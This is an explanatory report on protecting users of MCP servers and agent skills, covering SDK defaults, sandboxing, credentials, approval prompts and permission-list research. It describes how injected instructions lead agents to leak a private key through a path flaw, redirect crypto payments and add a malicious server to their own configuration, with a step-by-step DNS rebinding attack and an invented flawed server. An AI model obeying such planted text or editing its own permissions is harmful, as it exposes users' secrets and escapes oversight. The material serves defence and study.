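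The best compromise for a large registry is probably to scan every release before listing it and have people review only the changes most likely to cause harm. Reviewers could read changes to the most-downloaded 1% of skills, and any update that adds a new outside address or a command to download and run a program. Both postmark-mcp and the Paperclip copies would have met the second condition.

A short waiting period for new releases would also help. Outsiders identified both malicious PyPI packages within two hours, so a one-day delay could have protected most users if researchers could inspect the packages during the wait. Urgent security fixes would need a faster route. A person would have to read each of these changes before release, because attackers would otherwise label malicious updates as urgent.

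## Protecting users of applications that nobody has reviewed

Registry checks miss some harmful applications, and people install many others from places that don't check them at all. Without auditing each application, developers can protect users by fixing the components that many applications share, and hosts can protect them by limiting what an application can access.

### Safer defaults in shared parts

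Most developers who work with MCP use a software development kit (SDK), a library that sends and receives the protocol's messages for them. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* found that 81.1% of the applications it examined use an official SDK. A safer default in those SDKs can protect users even when an application's developers have never thought about the problem it addresses. It doesn't reach the other 18.9%, whose developers wrote their own messaging code.

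One such change protects against DNS rebinding, an attack on servers that run on a user's own computer:

1. The user runs an MCP server that accepts web requests without a password, because only programs on the same computer should be able to reach it.
2. The user visits the attacker's website. The browser lets a script on that site read replies only from the site's own name.
3. The attacker changes the network address behind that name to the address of the user's own computer.
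4. The name is still the same, so the browser lets the script talk to the local server and call its tools.

A server can block this attack by rejecting requests addressed to a hostname it doesn't recognize. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-66414 Detail*, the official TypeScript kit left this protection off by default before version 1.24.0. The Python kit turned it on by default for ordinary local servers in version 1.23.0. According to GitLab's advisory database, developers with custom low-level configurations still have to set it up themselves.

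A kit can't prevent most flaws, though. Of the 24 confirmed MCP flaws that He and colleagues collected, five were in kits, 11 in servers and eight in clients. Inadequate checks on input caused 18 of the 24. A kit can check that an argument is text, but it can't determine which folder a tool should stay inside unless the author declares one.

The kits also omit some protections that the MCP specification makes optional. *Compatibility at a Cost* (2026) reports that many agents inherit these gaps and advises developers not to assume that a kit contains every safeguard in the specification.

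### The dispute over the official kits

In April 2026, the security company OX Security asked for a much larger change. Its paper, *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, describes how the official kits start local servers. A developer gives the kit a command, and the kit runs it and returns a connection to the new server. If the command starts something other than an MCP server, the kit runs it before reporting an error.

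This is safe enough when the developer chooses the command, but OX Security found applications that let outsiders choose it. The agent builder Langflow had a settings page that accepted a start command from people who hadn't logged in, and more than 915 copies were publicly reachable. Another platform, Letta, offered only remote connections on its settings page, but its server also accepted a local start command if someone edited the request. LangChain's MCP adapter and the FastMCP framework pass commands to the kit in the same way, so applications built on them can have the same flaw.

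OX Security estimates the exposure at more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. These figures are a poor guide to how many applications an attacker could take over, because an application is open to this attack only if an outsider can influence the command.

The company proposed that developers either define a list of allowed commands in advance or enable an option whose name labels arbitrary commands as unsafe. The company says Anthropic called the behavior "expected" and declined to change it, arguing that developers are responsible for checking the input. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* takes a similar position on local servers, because a program that starts a server already controls it and the server can already run any code on that machine. The policy makes whoever deploys the server responsible for isolation.

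ARMO, another security company, also rejects OX Security's description of the problem. It points out that Jupyter, a programming tool popular with data scientists, has read start commands from configuration files since about 2015 without anyone calling this a critical vulnerability.

Anthropic and ARMO have the better argument that the flaw is in the applications, not the kit. The kit is meant to start programs, but a settings page should not let a stranger choose which program to start. A safer default could still have prevented some of these mistakes, because developers would have had to notice the danger before accepting commands from users. However, many hosts let their users add servers, so developers might switch the warning option on routinely and forget about it.

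A useful list of allowed commands has to restrict the arguments as well as the program's name. Flowise, another agent-building program, already had a list that allowed `npx`, which runs JavaScript packages, but `npx` has an option that runs any other command.

Unless the kits change, each application has to be fixed separately. Of the ten affected products listed on OX Security's page, three had a patch, six were marked only as reported, and one was marked as having a warning. Langflow's maintainers took from 11 January to 18 March to acknowledge the report directly.

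### Old copies

A fix in the kits reaches a project only when someone installs the new version, so it would not protect every downstream project instantly, as OX Security argues it would. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) notes that nobody in the MCP ecosystem has the authority to make people use secure versions.

One of Anthropic's own example servers was supposed to give read-only access to a Postgres database, but a flaw let an attacker run other commands. Anthropic retired the server in July 2025. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) found six weeks later that people were still downloading the npm package 21,000 times a week. Someone else had fixed the flaw in a fork, but anyone who installed the package under its old name still got the vulnerable code.

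A similar server for SQLite, another database, had been copied more than 5,000 times by the time Trend Micro described a flaw in it. Anthropic had already archived the project and planned no patch. It had clearly labelled the server as an example not meant for real use, but developers often build on examples and keep their mistakes. Releasing a corrected version before retiring a project would at least give new copies the safer code.

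Copying is even more common among skills. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) compared 137,470 skills and found that 66.8% had at least one close relative. In 95% of the matching pairs, the two skills had different authors. Starting from 938 skills with security-relevant code, the study traced 6,376 related skills belonging to 2,301 authors. Related skills don't necessarily contain the same flaw, but they give a reviewer who has confirmed a flaw in one skill a manageable list of owners to warn.

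### A note-taking server with a path flaw

Restriction by the host doesn't depend on anyone finding or repairing the flaw. The following server is invented:

```python
NOTES = "/home/user/notes/"

@tool
def read_note(name: str) -> str:
    return open(NOTES + name).read()

@tool
def save_note(name: str, text: str) -> None:
    open(NOTES + name, "w").write(text)
```

The author meant both tools to stay inside the notes folder, but neither checks the name. In a file path, `..` means the folder above, so the name `../.ssh/id_ed25519` leads out of the notes folder to a private key that lets the user log in to other computers.

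Experienced developers make this mistake too. Anthropic's official server for Git, a program that tracks versions of code, could be limited to one project, but versions before 2025.12.17 failed to check paths properly, so a request could reach other projects (He et al.).

A web page that the user's agent visits could contain hidden instructions to open the "note" at that path and paste its contents into a form. If the server has the user's full access, it returns the key, and the agent may submit it through the browser. The attacker could also run any command by having the agent use `save_note` to overwrite a file that the computer runs at login.

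Now suppose the host runs the server in a container that holds only the notes folder and has no network connection. The code still has the flaw, but the key isn't in the container, so the request fails.

| Attempt | Full access | Notes folder only, no network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the private key | Succeeds | Fails |
| Overwrite a login file | Succeeds | Fails |
| Read any of the user's notes | Succeeds | Succeeds |
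| Overwrite any of the notes | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Have a malicious version of the server send notes out itself | Succeeds | Fails |
| Have the agent send notes out through the browser | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The folder limit protects the key. Cutting off the network alone wouldn't have helped, because a flawed but non-malicious server returns the key to the agent, which has its own connection. The network limit protects against a malicious server sending the notes out directly.

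An attacker who can influence the agent can still steal or overwrite every note. They could also save a note containing new instructions, which the agent might follow in a later session. Making the folder read-only would prevent the attacker from overwriting or adding notes, but the user could no longer save notes either. Backups protect better against lost notes, though they don't prevent theft.

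### Credentials and approval

Many servers connect to an online account, so their containers often have to hold an access key. If one key covers the user's email, files and code, a flaw in any server that holds it exposes all three. Cancelling the key also disconnects everything that uses it. Giving each server a separate key that is valid for an hour limits a thief to one service and a short period, although an hour is long enough to copy a lot of email.

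Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends starting with a few low-risk permissions and requesting others when the agent first needs them. However, if a server doesn't specify which permissions it needs at the start, the client should, under the protocol, request every permission the server lists. A careless server author can therefore leave users with a credential that grants much more access than necessary.

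Hosts can also ask users for approval before a risky action. Under the same guidance, a host that offers one-click installation of local servers must show the complete start command and wait for the user to agree. This protects people who understand the command and take the time to read it. The guidance also recommends running the server in a sandbox, which matters more for everyone else.

### AgentBound

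Setting limits by hand for thousands of servers would take a long time. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025), in *AgentBound*, automated most of the work for MCP servers. Their system resembles the permissions on an Android phone, where an app has to declare that it uses the camera or the internet. It has four steps:

1. *Generate a list.* A language model reads the server's code and documentation and lists the capabilities it needs, such as reading files or contacting other computers. It can choose only from a fixed vocabulary. The model writes five drafts, and a stronger model merges them and can check them against the code.
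2. *Review it.* The server's developer corrects the list and distributes it with the server.
3. *Get consent.* When the agent starts the server, the user turns the general capabilities into specific permissions. For example, "read files" becomes read access to one folder. The system refuses any permission that the list doesn't cover.
4. *Enforce it.* The server runs in a container with only the approved folders and settings, and a firewall blocks every network address except the approved ones.

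The server's code stays the same, so this can work even if the author has abandoned the project. Someone else would then have to do the review in step 2.

Bühler and colleagues generated lists for 296 of the most popular servers and report that 80.9% were correct. That figure is based on answers from 21 developers, 17 of whom accepted the list for their server. The team had sent 96 of the lists to the servers' developers, but 71 didn't reply and four were still discussing theirs. With so few answers, the true share could be anywhere from about 60% to 92%.

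Two of the researchers also wrote their own lists for 48 servers, and the generated lists agreed with theirs on 96.4% of individual capabilities. Most servers need only a few capabilities, so much of this agreement was on capabilities that a server doesn't need. Only 28 of the 48 lists matched completely. Of the 29 differences, 23 were missing permissions, which could stop part of a server from working until someone corrected the list. The other six were unnecessary permissions, which are more dangerous because the server works normally and the user has no reason to notice them.

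The protection was also partial. The researchers first wrote a server that steals a private key:

- With full access, it read the key and sent it out.
- Without a network connection, it read the key but couldn't send it.
- With file limits as well, it couldn't read the key.

They then tested the limits on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from public collections. The limits stopped the attack in eight, failed in five, and stopped only some of several attacks in the last. One failure was a clock server that never exceeded its permissions, but its description included instructions for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency payments made through a different tool.

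A restricted server took 0.1 to 0.4 seconds longer to start, and each operation took less than a millisecond longer on average. Generating two sets of lists for the 296 servers cost $99.25, or about 17 cents per list. At that price, one list for each of the 39,884 repositories that Sun and colleagues collected would cost about $6,700.

These results may not hold in the long tail, because even the least popular of the 296 servers had 59 GitHub stars. The system also confines only servers on the user's own machine. Two further weaknesses matter for deliberately malicious servers:

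- The model builds the list from the server's own code. For four of the test servers, the list came from a harmless original, so the attacker's address wasn't on it. A server that was malicious from its first release has no harmless original, and its list could present the attacker's address as a normal requirement.
- The container installs the server's package before the firewall starts. If a package runs its own code during installation, that code could contact the attacker while the network is still open.

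### Permission lists for skills

Skills already have an optional `allowed-tools` field that looks like a permission list, but in at least one major agent it only switches off confirmation prompts, and few authors fill it in. In their October 2026 study, Pandey and colleagues give two further reasons why a host can't use the field as a full permission list. Nothing checks it against the skill's files, and it can't express access to credentials or to environment variables, which often contain access keys.

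When authors filled in the field, their entries matched what the files could do in only 166 of 770 cases. Most of the errors were omissions, which leave the confirmation prompts in place for the missing tools. But 304 authors listed a tool their skill didn't need, which switches off a useful prompt.

A host could instead work out the permissions by reading the skill's files or by watching a test run. Pandey and colleagues did both for nearly all of the 6,309 skills in their study. They measured the attack surface, which is everything a skill could do with the agent's access, whether or not its author meant harm. Of the 3,339 skills with at least one risk, 1,653 showed risks only in their files, 708 only in the test run, and 978 in both.

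Each method is better at finding certain kinds of problem:

| Risk | Skills flagged by reading | Skills flagged by running |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside components that nobody has vetted | 703 | 1 |
| Authority that goes beyond the task | 776 | 182 |
| Harm that could spread beyond the skill | 526 | 730 |

The two methods use different evidence, so the table shows which one finds more of each risk but not exactly how much more. A test session covers so little of a skill that a permission list based on that session would block many legitimate actions.

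Lists based on the files have the opposite problem. They would give half of the skills a shell, which can also read files, contact a server and do most other things. Permission to use a shell therefore restricts almost nothing unless the shell runs in a container with its own limits on files and network access.

Most of the skills that need such limits are probably not malicious. Of the skills Pandey and colleagues rated as highly or critically exposed, 1,306 were not judged malicious and 315 were. A registry that removed only malicious skills would leave the larger group in place.

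### Whether restriction can replace auditing

A strong enough sandbox nearly removes the need to audit a very simple tool. A calculator with no access to files, the network or credentials can do little except give a wrong answer or return text that misleads the agent.

Among the 296 servers in Bühler and colleagues' study, 83.1% needed outgoing network access and 74.1% needed to read files, so at least 57% needed both. A server with both can leak anything in the folders it is allowed to read if it can also reach an address the attacker can read. An assistant that manages someone's email has to read private messages and send new ones. Removing either ability would make it safer but also much less useful.

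An application can also do harm using only the permissions its user has granted. For example, postmark-mcp sent its secret copies through the email service it needed for its ordinary work, so a network limit that allowed only that service would not have stopped them. A financial skill that recommends products for a hidden commission needs only permission to give advice. Someone has to read the code or the text to find either problem.

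Approval prompts don't make up for the lack of review. Pandey and colleagues cite evidence that people get used to security warnings, and an agent can easily show dozens of prompts a day. AgentBound could add more, because users have to approve each new folder they work in. A host should ask for approval only before actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting files, making payments or writing to a new recipient.

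An approval prompt also has to show the user what will change. OX Security describes an attack on the coding assistant Windsurf in which hidden instructions led the agent to add a malicious server to its own configuration file. Windsurf didn't show the user the edit, and the new server started without further approval. Hosts should keep agents from editing the files that control the agents' permissions.

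Restriction can still make audits much quicker, because checking whether a generated list fits a server's purpose takes far less time than reading all of its code. At two minutes each, one person could check the lists for all 39,884 repositories in about eight months, compared with 80 years for a full review at four hours each. The check would catch a note-taking server whose list includes shell commands, but not an email server that misuses its email access.

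Reviewers can also use the lists to decide where to spend their remaining time. The most dangerous skills combine access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send data out. Pandey and colleagues found this combination in 628 of the 6,309 skills. One person spending half an hour on each could read all 628 in about two months.
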